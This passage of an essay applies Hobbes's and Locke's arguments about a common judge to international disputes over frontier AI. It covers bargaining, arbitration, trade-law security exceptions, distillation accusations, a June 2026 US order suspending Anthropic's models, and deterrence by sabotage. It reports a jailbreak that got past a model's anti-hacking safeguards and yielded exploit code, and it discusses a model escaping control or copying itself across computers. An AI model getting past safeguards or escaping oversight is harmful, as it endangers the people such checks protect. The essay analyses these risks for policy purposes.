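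Other experiments have given one person the power to punish. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied Ugandan farmers who already belonged to the same producer cooperatives (1,543 farmers in 50 cooperatives, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011)). Centralized punishment promoted cooperation, and the farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one the researchers had chosen at random. Since both kinds of monitor could punish, Baldassarri and Grossman attribute part of the effect to legitimacy.

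Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, came closer to a social contract by letting players transfer their power to punish to somebody else. Groups in which everyone kept that power failed to overcome free riding. Groups whose members could transfer it sustained cooperation, because players who contributed but did not want to punish gave their power to others willing to punish for the good of the group.

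Punishment by a central authority does not always work better than punishment by peers. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment was more effective, but adds that this result can reverse when the group elects the authority. Outside punishers can also reduce cooperation. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid third parties to punish, and the people punished then contributed less to others.

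The power to punish also does not have to belong to one person. The review *Punishment* lists several experiments in which punishment promoted cooperation better when the group had to agree on it. A large group of states might be able to punish this way if it did not need the consent of the accused. Two states could not, because the accused would have to vote for its own punishment.

In most of these games, the players can see how much everyone contributed, so they may disagree about what is fair but rarely about what happened. Governments judging each other's AI programmes would often be unsure of the facts as well. *Locke's state of nature and its epistemic deficit* suggests that war in Locke's state of nature comes mainly from problems of knowledge, and that solving them would require only a very limited government. If that is right, states may need reliable inspectors more than a court.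 But inspectors could not settle which rule of fairness the feuding players should follow or how much risk two governments should accept.

### Settling disputes without a judge

Hobbes says that a dispute without an arbitrator must end in blows or remain undecided, but people often settle disputes by bargaining, without establishing who was right. Ripstein similarly says that two calm and intelligent parties may see that both will lose by raising the stakes.

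Bargaining can work because both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two states want something worth 10. If they fight over it, each has a 50% chance of winning and loses 3 either way, so fighting is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to each. Any division that gives each more than 2, such as 6 and 4, is better for both. In a dispute about an AI model, the state where it was built might delay the release by two months or remove the ability that worried the other state, and get something in return. Neither state would have to admit that the other was right about the danger.

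Bargaining is harder when both sides are confident of winning. If each state thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would expect to get 9 − 3 = 6 from fighting, and no division of 10 gives 6 to both. Both could honestly believe this, since nobody knows how much the newest AI would help in a conflict.

Some disputes also leave little room for compromise. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot get them back. Hobbes recommends taking turns or drawing lots for goods that people can neither divide nor share. Drawing lots might be a sensible way to decide who gets a house, but few governments would accept it as a way to decide whether to risk a catastrophe.

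Two governments could also both remain judges if they agreed beforehand how to settle disagreements. They might decide that neither would allow the release of a model unless both approved. Hobbes was therefore too quick to conclude that a controversy must remain open if both parties may judge it, because a tie-breaking rule can settle it. Requiring both governments' approval, however, would always favour the one that wanted to stop a release, even if its real motive was to hold back a competitor. The two might also disagree about whether an updated version of an approved model needed approval again.

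Any bargain can lead to a dispute of that kind, since the parties must judge for themselves whether they have kept it. They may be able to settle the new dispute by bargaining too, especially if they expect to deal with each other for years and no single mistake would be fatal. But what each side gets from a bargain depends largely on what it can offer or threaten. A small country worried about a foreign model might have little of either, so it would have more to gain from a judge than the United States or China would.

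## Whether the argument carries over from persons to states

Hobbes and Locke both gave rulers as real examples of the state of nature, but neither proposed a judge with authority over them. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to base an international AI authority on their argument. They may have failed to apply their own reasoning to states, or they may have thought that states can do without a common judge though persons cannot. If the second explanation is right, much of the case for an international authority depends on whether frontier AI takes away whatever made states safer.

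### Rulers with nobody above them

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes expects some readers to doubt that people ever lived in a war of everyone against everyone. He points to kings, who are always in "the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. Hobbes counts this as war even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

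Hobbes then explains why kings can bear it. By arming themselves, "they uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", so the misery that individuals suffer without a government does not follow. He thinks much of that misery comes from uncertainty. Nobody ploughs, builds or trades if a stranger may carry off the result, and everyone fears a violent death. Behind a guarded frontier, a farmer can expect to harvest what he sows. But this depends on armies protecting farmers' work, which could change.

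Locke answers the same doubt with the same example in section 14 of the *Second Treatise*, where he says that all rulers of independent governments are in a state of nature, whether or not they have formed leagues. Only an agreement to form a single political community ends that condition. Other agreements, like the bargain between the Swiss and the Indian, bind the parties without ending it. A treaty between the United States and China to limit the training of AI models would therefore bind both countries but leave them in a state of nature.

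A treaty that set up a tribunal would be harder to classify. It might supply the settled law and the judge that Locke finds missing in the state of nature, but only for the two states' disputes about AI.

Locke never explains why states should not go further, but he comes close in later sections of the *Second Treatise of Government*. There he calls a community's power to deal with outsiders "federative", and includes in it the power to make war, peace and alliances. He says standing laws can guide this power much less than they guide government at home, because so much depends on what foreigners do and on changing interests, so he leaves most of it to the prudence of whoever holds it. This seems to describe AI policy fairly well, since a rule about the size of training runs may be out of date before the parties ratify it.

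*The Script of Alliance* warns against reading too much into this passage. Locke treats making treaties (*foedera*) as the central feature of the federative power, and his natural law allows states to take on binding obligations. On this reading, the same part of government that acts prudently abroad also carries the state's duties under international law.

States also differ from persons in what they may punish. Locke's individuals may punish a wrong done to a stranger. Most of his readers have assumed that states may do the same, but Tuckness (2008), in *Punishment, Property, and the Limits of Altruism*, argues that they may not, or at least not to the same extent. A government has only the powers its people gave it, and people might reasonably refuse to let it spend their money and lives on punishing wrongs that do not affect them. Tuckness thinks Locke's argument for this is open to serious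 objections, including that it overemphasizes self-preservation.

If Tuckness reads Locke correctly, a weak state has even fewer protectors than a weak person. When criminals use a foreign model to attack its hospitals, its neighbours may lack the authority to punish anyone on its behalf. But if a model endangered the whole world, every government could say that it was defending its own people. Locke's theory would then allow a great many states to act as judge and executioner at once, which would likely cause feuds.

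### How states differ from persons

The best-known discussion of Hobbes's remark about gladiators is by the international relations theorist Hedley Bull, in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981). Bull does not find it obvious that Hobbes was inconsistent, because individuals form states partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and mankind as a whole has no outsiders to fear. He also suspects that Hobbes was willing to accept international anarchy for the sake of order at home. Even states that agreed to disarm completely would want to keep enough force to maintain order within their borders, and that force would worry their neighbours. States that agreed to give up military AI would be in a similar position. They would probably keep the models that find and repair weaknesses in their banks and power grids before hackers do, and those models could also be used to find weaknesses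 to exploit in other states' systems.

Bull then describes a deeper problem with comparing states to persons, which he traces to the followers of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. In Hobbes's argument, even the strongest person has to fear the weakest, who can kill him by a secret plot or with the help of others. States are much harder to destroy. Bull cites Spinoza's observation that a person falls asleep every day, is often ill and eventually grows old, whereas a commonwealth can arrange a defence that does not depend on any one of its members. He also cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war never consists of a single blow and that even a defeat may do only temporary harm.

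States are not equally vulnerable either. Great powers have less to fear than small ones, and islands have often had less to fear than countries with long land borders. Between the world wars, people called Canada a "fireproof house", while Belgium was far more exposed. A state as safe as Canada was then has little reason to accept a judge for its own protection.

Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, tries to answer objections of this kind. He takes four differences between persons and states from the political theorist Charles Beitz. Two of them amount to much the same thing, that persons in a state of nature are solitary and independent while states have allies and need one another. Sætra replies that Hobbes's state of nature contains families and alliances, and that Hobbes's list of what it lacks, from farming to clocks, follows a literary convention of exaggeration.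 If persons in the state of nature were better off than the list suggests, the gap between their condition and that of states is smaller than Hobbes claimed. But people would also have less reason to leave a milder state of nature.

Beitz's third difference is that agreements between states can have some enforcement behind them, while agreements in the state of nature have none. Sætra points out that Hobbes thought some promises were binding even in the state of nature, such as a promise to pay a ransom. The fourth difference is that states have unequal power. Sætra argues that nuclear weapons and digital technology have made strong states vulnerable too, and that the people who decide for states can be assassinated. The point about assassination is weak because a murdered president has a successor, which is what Spinoza said distinguished a commonwealth from a man.

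Sætra's other argument does not depend on states resembling persons. Hobbes valued government only for what it does for individuals, and as Bull also notes, his theory gives nobody a reason to prefer his own sovereign to a foreign one. The test of the states system is then whether the people who live under it are safe. Locke allows a similar view when he writes that all mankind would be one community if corrupt men had not made smaller ones necessary. If states are only a means to safety, a state's ability to survive a disaster is little evidence that the system keeps people safe. Millions of German and Japanese citizens died in the Second World War, although both states survived it.

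Sætra applies this test to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to climate change, and concludes that the states system fails it, although he also mentions that states managed to reduce the gases that damage the ozone layer. He discusses AI only through other people's work, citing the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh on climate change and AI, and Nick Bostrom, who argues that advances in science and technology are making the world more vulnerable. Sætra agrees that the world is becoming more vulnerable but thinks that the old debate about international anarchy already covers the problem.

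Sætra acknowledges that a world state might be too large to be stable, and that critics fear it would be a despotism. Governments are unlikely to agree to create one, and trying to create one by conquest, in a world full of nuclear and biological weapons, could be worse than the dangers it was meant to remove. He thinks the most likely route is a gradual transfer of power to a body such as the UN, but that even this is not very likely.

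### Arbitration without a world government

Hobbes may offer something between world government and none. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he says that the law of nations is the same as the law of nature, and that it requires the same of commonwealths as of persons who have no government. His laws of nature include the rules about judging that earlier sections took from *Of Other Laws of Nature*. Parties to a dispute should submit it to an arbitrator, and nobody should be arbitrator in his own cause. Together, the two chapters imply that rulers owe one another impartial arbitration, although they have no sovereign. Bull does not go that far, but he includes a willingness to arbitrate among the "articles of peace" that Hobbes recommends to states.

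An arbitrator has much less power than a sovereign. States can choose one for a single dispute and keep their armies, and the arbitrator may be unable to force them to obey. The states give up only insisting that their own interpretation of justice prevail.

Hobbes attaches a condition to all these duties. The laws of nature always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act on that wish only when doing so is safe. A man who keeps every promise among people who keep none makes himself "a prey to others". But a man who can count on others to follow the rules and still refuses to follow them is seeking war.

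How far this condition excuses a state depends on what the state would risk. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the number of chips in each data centre, and an arbitrator must decide whether one centre is over the limit. Either government could lose that case and be little worse off. It would be far more dangerous for one of them to delete its most capable model on an arbitrator's orders while the other secretly kept an equally capable one. Hobbes's condition would probably excuse a government for refusing the second kind of arbitration, but not for refusing all arbitration.

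Hobbes's own objection to relying on arbitration appears in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*. He says that if a great multitude of people would follow the laws of nature with no power over them, then all mankind might do so too, and nobody would need a government. He plainly thinks they would not. He adds that accepting a single judgment only for the length of a battle or war is not enough, because people who unite against an enemy turn on each other once it has gone.

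This is a good reason to doubt that states will always obey arbitrators, but it proves less than it seems to, because governments often obey judges who could not force them to. *Hobbes on the International Rule of Law* (2014) observes that it is hardly easier to show that law constrained a state when the state complies with its own domestic law than when it complies with international law. A president who loses a case in the supreme court normally gives way, although the president commands the army and the judges do not. Habit, public opinion and the wish to rely on the court next time may all play a part. All three are weaker between rival powers, though not absent.

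Hobbes gives a reason to keep agreements even without an enforcer. He tells the fool, who would break his word whenever it benefited him, that nobody in a state of war can survive without allies, and that no group would knowingly take in a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat them. The argument applies well to a small country that depends on its partners for chips and access to foreign models. It is less persuasive for a superpower, which could ignore an arbitrator and survive the loss of its allies' trust, unless those allies supplied something it could not make itself.

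Immanuel Kant gave a different answer in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). According to Bull, Kant accepted Hobbes's account of how states behave and dismissed Grotius and his followers, who thought that law already restrained states, as "miserable comforters". Kant expected states to become more peaceful as they changed from within. Once they were constitutional republics, they could form a league that earlier rulers could not have kept together. This would avoid Hobbes's difficulty about creating a sovereign by agreement.

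Kant's league would have no power to coerce its members. According to Sætra, Kant thought that a world state would be too large to work well and that peoples would not give up their sovereignty to it, and some critics reply that a league without coercive power is little different from what exists now. A more immediate problem for frontier AI is that China is a one-party state, so a league of constitutional governments would exclude one of the two states whose disputes matter most. The technology could be developed before China changes.

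A body with narrower authority might fit Locke's argument better than either a league or a world state. *Property and International Relations* finds in his work a limited and plural kind of sovereignty, which can overlap with anarchy instead of replacing it. If authority can be divided this way, states could accept a judge for one class of AI models and remain independent in everything else. Hobbes would ask who decided which disputes fell under that judge's authority, which is a reasonable question because AI is part of so much else, from weapons to banking.

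### What frontier AI changes

Hobbes exempted states from his argument because their weapons protect industry at home. This mostly holds in an AI race, and in one respect it holds better than it did for cannon, because a model that helps an army plan may also help a factory or a hospital, while a cannon produces nothing in peacetime. The data centres and power stations that states build to compete are also industry themselves.

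The protection could fail if the race turned violent. A government that would not accept its rival's lead might sabotage the rival's data centres and electricity supply, making industry the first target. The protection could also fail without a foreign attack, because a model that escaped its developers' control would threaten the people it was meant to protect at least as much as it threatened foreigners, unlike the guns on Hobbes's frontiers, which point outwards. This danger is usually called loss of control, as opposed to misuse, in which people use a working model to do harm.

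The comparison between persons and states may depend on security as well as industry. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people in a state of nature have no security of living out their natural lives. Suppose that an AI race carries a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills most people. The chance of getting through fifty years without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, it is about 95%. Shops and factories might do good business in both cases, but in the first a child would not have the security Hobbes described. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and some experts would call both far too high.

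Loss of control could also be an exception to Clausewitz's claim that no single blow decides a war. If an uncontrolled system far more capable than people killed or permanently subdued them, a large country would have no later campaign in which to recover. Wealth and oceans would give little protection, so the United States would be about as exposed as Belgium. AI seems to remove the difference between strong and weak states, and between states and persons, only in this extreme case. If a model merely copied itself onto thousands of computers and caused a month of disruption, a rich state would repair the damage sooner than a poor one.

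Misuse of AI preserves more of the difference between persons and states. A terrorist group with a capable model might start an epidemic, and a state with good laboratories and vaccine factories would have a much better chance of withstanding it than a state without them. Governments would usually survive even a terrible epidemic, though by Sætra's test their survival would count for little against the deaths.

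In Hobbes's account of equality, even the weakest man is dangerous as well as exposed to danger, so the strongest has a reason to make peace with him. People tend to forget this when they say that AI exposes everyone to the same danger. Loss of control would expose Kenya to an American or Chinese mistake without giving Kenya any way to threaten either country. Misuse comes closer to Hobbes's equality, because a stolen or freely published model could give a small state or a gang the means for a "secret machination". Even so, the strongest states may respond by guarding their models more closely and denying them to others, which does not require a common judge.

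The United States and China can hurt each other, so Hobbes's argument fits them better than it fits the world as a whole. It may fit them even better as AI improves. Bull stresses that, for Hobbes, two states that each seek safety through superior power have a real conflict, not just a misunderstanding, because they cannot both be superior. If each believes that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, reassurances will not help much.

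Bull's remark that mankind has no outside enemy may need revising too. An uncontrolled AI would be one, and governments might unite against it as they would against an invader. But an invader is visible. Before any loss of control, governments would disagree about whether the enemy was real, and afterwards it might be too late to organise.

The sceptics' best evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. Bull asked in 1981 whether these weapons had made states as fragile as Hobbes's individuals, since a nuclear war could be the single blow that Clausewitz ruled out. He noted that they had not driven states towards a world government. Many people thought they had made anarchy easier to live with, because fear of death restrained both superpowers. The two rivals had no judge, but they worked out rules for arms control and for avoiding crises while continuing to threaten each other, and they have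 still not fought a nuclear war.

AI could go the same way, and this precedent matters a lot where the danger is that one state will use AI to attack another. It is less reassuring about loss of control. Deterrence works by giving a government a reason not to order an attack, and accidents happen without an order. A threat might stop a rival from starting a dangerous project if the rival's government saw the danger or feared the threat, but it would not make the project safer once it had begun. Nuclear weapons can also go off by accident, but engineers understand warheads far better than they understand frontier models.

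Another sceptical argument is that a danger large enough to justify a common judge may be large enough to make one unnecessary. In an invented example, two states can each race to build a powerful model or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10, and if both race, the gains and losses cancel out. Each project also carries a chance q of a disaster in which each state would lose 1000.

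If q is 0.5%, each project gives each state an expected loss of 5. A state that races alone then gets 10 − 5 = 5, more than the 0 it gets if both hold back. If its rival is already racing, it gets −10 − 5 = −15 by holding back and about −10 by racing. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up at about −10 when they could have had 0. Hobbes's sovereign is supposed to rescue people from this kind of trap.

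If q is 2%, each project lowers each state's expected payoff by 20. If its rival holds back, a state that races gets 10 − 20 = −10, so it does better to hold back as well. If its rival races, holding back gives −30 and racing gives about −40. Once both states see the danger, neither has any reason to race, and they need no judge to stop them.

The two states may not both see this. Suppose the first believes that q is 0.5% and the second believes it is 2%. The first races because it expects to gain, while the second holds back and expects to lose 30. By its own estimate, the second would gain by stopping the project by any means that set it back less than 30, which could include an attack. It would also welcome a judge. The first would not, because it expects racing to leave it 5 better off than if both held back, and a judge might order it to stop. The first would accept a judge only if it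 came to share the second's estimate, or if it thought refusing would leave it more than 5 worse off.

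## How leading states judge their own AI cases today

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a judge whose rulings on frontier AI would bind it. Each decides for itself whether its companies' models are safe and when its security excuses it from an international rule. Each also judges the other. In June 2026, the American government went further and enforced its own judgment on a model that people in many countries were using.

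### Whether a state's own AI is safe

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also recalled that Vice President J. D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. The White House's summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), calls the alternative "real AI sovereignty".

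The United States accepts some international texts on AI. Like China, it signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, but a government can sign such a declaration and still make the final decisions about its own models. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a necessity, though he meant national frameworks.

At home, the American government leaves most of the judging to the companies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can choose to show a new model to the government up to 30 days before release. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by Daily, Halse and colleagues, quotes a White House statement that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. Trump had called off an earlier signing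 because he disliked the text. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that he told journalists the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing to get in the way of its lead. In September he brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as "focused mainly on self-regulation".

China controls its companies more formally. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer a public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Many of the prohibitions are political, such as the ban on content that calls for the overthrow of the state. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a Chinese developer that offers nothing to that public, even if it has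 many users abroad. Chinese regulators may still restrain such a company in other ways, but these rules protect people in China.

China is much friendlier to international institutions in its public statements. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But China also insisted on respect for national sovereignty in the 2023 initiative, and it did not offer in either proposal to let outsiders overrule it about a Chinese model. The two governments disagree about whether a world body should exist, but neither has so far offered to obey one.

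The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, thinks the United States and China have grown alike in another way. Its *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call* argues that the American government's idea of digital sovereignty "closely mirrors the Chinese approach", and cites the order of 2 June as an example. This somewhat overstates what the order's voluntary scheme does. The comparison better fits the events of 12 June.

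### Whether a rule applies at all

A state that has accepted a rule may still claim the right to decide when its security exempts it. The best-known example of a self-judging clause is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. The article lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, as long as it falls under one of a few headings, such as action taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

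For decades it was unclear how much the words "which it considers" let a state decide for itself. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted goods that Ukrainian traders were sending across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that the matter concerned its security and the panel had no power to examine it. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the panel could not review such a claim.

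The panel disagreed with Russia about who decides, and divided the question into parts. A panel can decide for itself whether there is a war or an emergency, because that is a matter of fact. The state decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith. It also decides which measures are necessary, so long as they have some plausible connection with the emergency. The panel then found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions were plausibly connected with it, so Russia won the case.

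This is a compromise between letting the state judge everything and letting a court do so. A state cannot claim a war that does not exist, but in a real one it has wide freedom to choose its response. Such a test would restrain governments less in a dispute over frontier AI, because they might honestly disagree about whether there was an emergency, and a panel of trade specialists would be poorly qualified to decide.

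The United States has not accepted even this much review. In December 2022, WTO panels found that no emergency justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States rejected the rulings, arguing that the WTO may not second-guess a member's view of its own security. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments. WTO rulings do not take effect while an appeal is pending, so the appeal put them on hold indefinitely.

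Three days after those rulings, China complained to the WTO about American export controls on advanced chips, which companies need to train frontier models. The United States agreed to talk but repeated that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. The complaint has produced no ruling. If a panel did hear it, the United States might not need to show an emergency, because Article XXI also covers trade in goods that supply a military establishment, and American officials say the chips help China's armed forces. A panel that followed the 2019 reasoning would still examine whether that claim was true.

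The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has a broader exclusion. Parties need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The text does not include the words "which it considers", so a party could in principle be wrong about whether an activity concerns national security. But the convention creates no court to decide whether a party is wrong. It creates only a conference of the parties, and leaves the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, and China took no part in negotiating it.

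These exclusions matter more for AI than for steel, because the same model may both write advertisements and find weaknesses in a foreign power grid. A government that wanted to exempt a model from an international rule could usually cite a military or intelligence use, often truthfully.

### Whether a rival has done wrong

In September 2026 three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation means sending a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another one. It can save the company training the new model a lot of research and computing.

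Chinese officials had already defended the practice in July, telling American officials that it was a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. They have a point, since AI companies everywhere use distillation, often to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the technique is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about whose models the Chinese companies used. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

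Hobbes's distinction between questions of fact and questions of right fits this dispute. The question of fact is who sent the queries and what they did with the answers. American companies have the records of the queries, and Chinese companies know what went into their training data, so neither side can see all the evidence. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique thinks it "almost certainly" explains much of DeepSeek's past progress. None of these sources has examined both sets of records.

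No treaty establishes whether one country's companies have the right to learn from the published answers of another's. A breach of a company's terms of service normally leads to a private lawsuit. An American court could hear one, but the plaintiff might struggle to collect from a company with few assets in the United States, and each side would probably not see the other's courts as neutral. The American agencies that made the accusation work for a government that wants its companies to stay ahead, and the Chinese officials who rejected it work for one that wants its companies to catch up.

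### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government's most forceful judgment so far was against an American company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners, for finding and repairing software weaknesses. American and British government testers had helped look for holes in Fable's safeguards before the release.

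Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way past some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

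On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal charges. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

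The two sides give different accounts of the hours before the letter. According to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the model a threat. These accounts could both be true, since a company with 90 minutes to decide might well have said no.

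#### The evidence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the government lifted the order, reports that Fable, once jailbroken, had identified several software flaws and in one case had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration.

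If that is right, the Amazon report gave little reason to treat Fable differently from models that stayed on sale. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, with a great deal of money at stake, so its claims should be treated with the same caution as the government's. Sacks thought the jailbreak was far more serious and said it made a cyber weapon operable. The administration might also have reasoned that a way past one safeguard could lead to ways past the others, even if it had revealed nothing new so far. No independent body that both sides had agreed to trust compared the two accounts.

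Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the standard for jailbreaks. Anthropic holds that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, and that requiring withdrawal for each narrow one would halt almost all new releases. It thinks developers should make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and monitor use of the model so they can quickly stop any attack that succeeds. The government never published its own standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observes that the government also did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, although Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it four days later.

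#### Who decided

Lutnick signed the letter, and few others seem to have had a formal say. In July a congressional committee questioned Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. According to S&P Global (2026), he told the committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses models independently. He also said that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications.

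Kessler may be right that the department had done its own analysis. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked to see it on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked which evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide whether to restore access.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer, because the model never leaves the company's computers. The government could reply that repeated questions let a rival copy the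 model by distillation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible. He notes, though, that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

#### How the order ended

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations the government had approved. Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether, citing his own department's evaluation of the risks. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company says the department's researchers tested the old and new safeguards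 and found both extremely strong. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. The public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

The officials who imposed the order also decided what would count as a remedy and whether Anthropic had supplied it. The negotiations may have improved the safeguards, and the government changed its mind when it had new evidence, but a judge with a stake in the case can do both.

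#### Who could appeal

Under *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's actions has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary. He can decide without a hearing but must explain his decision in writing, and it is final. The order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. Anthropic would therefore have been appealing to Under Secretary Kessler against an order signed by his superior, Lutnick.

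American courts have less power to review export controls than most other agency decisions. Judges can usually strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers war and national defense, exempts export control from this review and from the duty to consult the public about new rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, urged Congress in 1991 to repeal a similar exemption in an older export law, but Congress put one into the current law in 2018. People can still argue in court that an agency has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The government may show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side.

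Legion LegalTech, an American company that relied on the models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the company's lawyers. The order had lasted 18 days, and no court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

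Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standard procedure for testing a claim like Amazon's. He wants Congress to create a review agency for AI security. In War on the Rocks, he also calls for written decisions, strict time limits and review by judges, with the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic likewise says government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. These reforms would provide a better judge for disputes between the American government and American companies.

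### Deterrence by sabotage

The June order bound Anthropic because the company is subject to American law. A government that wanted to stop a foreign project would need another method, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

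Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence if success might let the rival dominate everyone else. Because each side knows this, each has reason not to make such a bid. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already roughly describes where the superpowers stand. A worried state could begin by spying on the project, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil its training runs, and finally bomb its data centres.

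The scheme appeals to states that cannot agree on a judge, because it does not require one. Each state watches the others, decides whether one of them has begun a bid for dominance, and chooses how forcefully to attack it with cyberweapons or missiles. Each state is therefore both judge and executioner, as each person is in Locke's state of nature.

Much depends on how often a state would misjudge its rival's AI projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in twenty of the rival's large projects is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies recognise 90% of such bids but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects. Of every 1000 projects, they would flag 45 of the 50 real bids and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless, even though the agencies judge 90% of each kind correctly.

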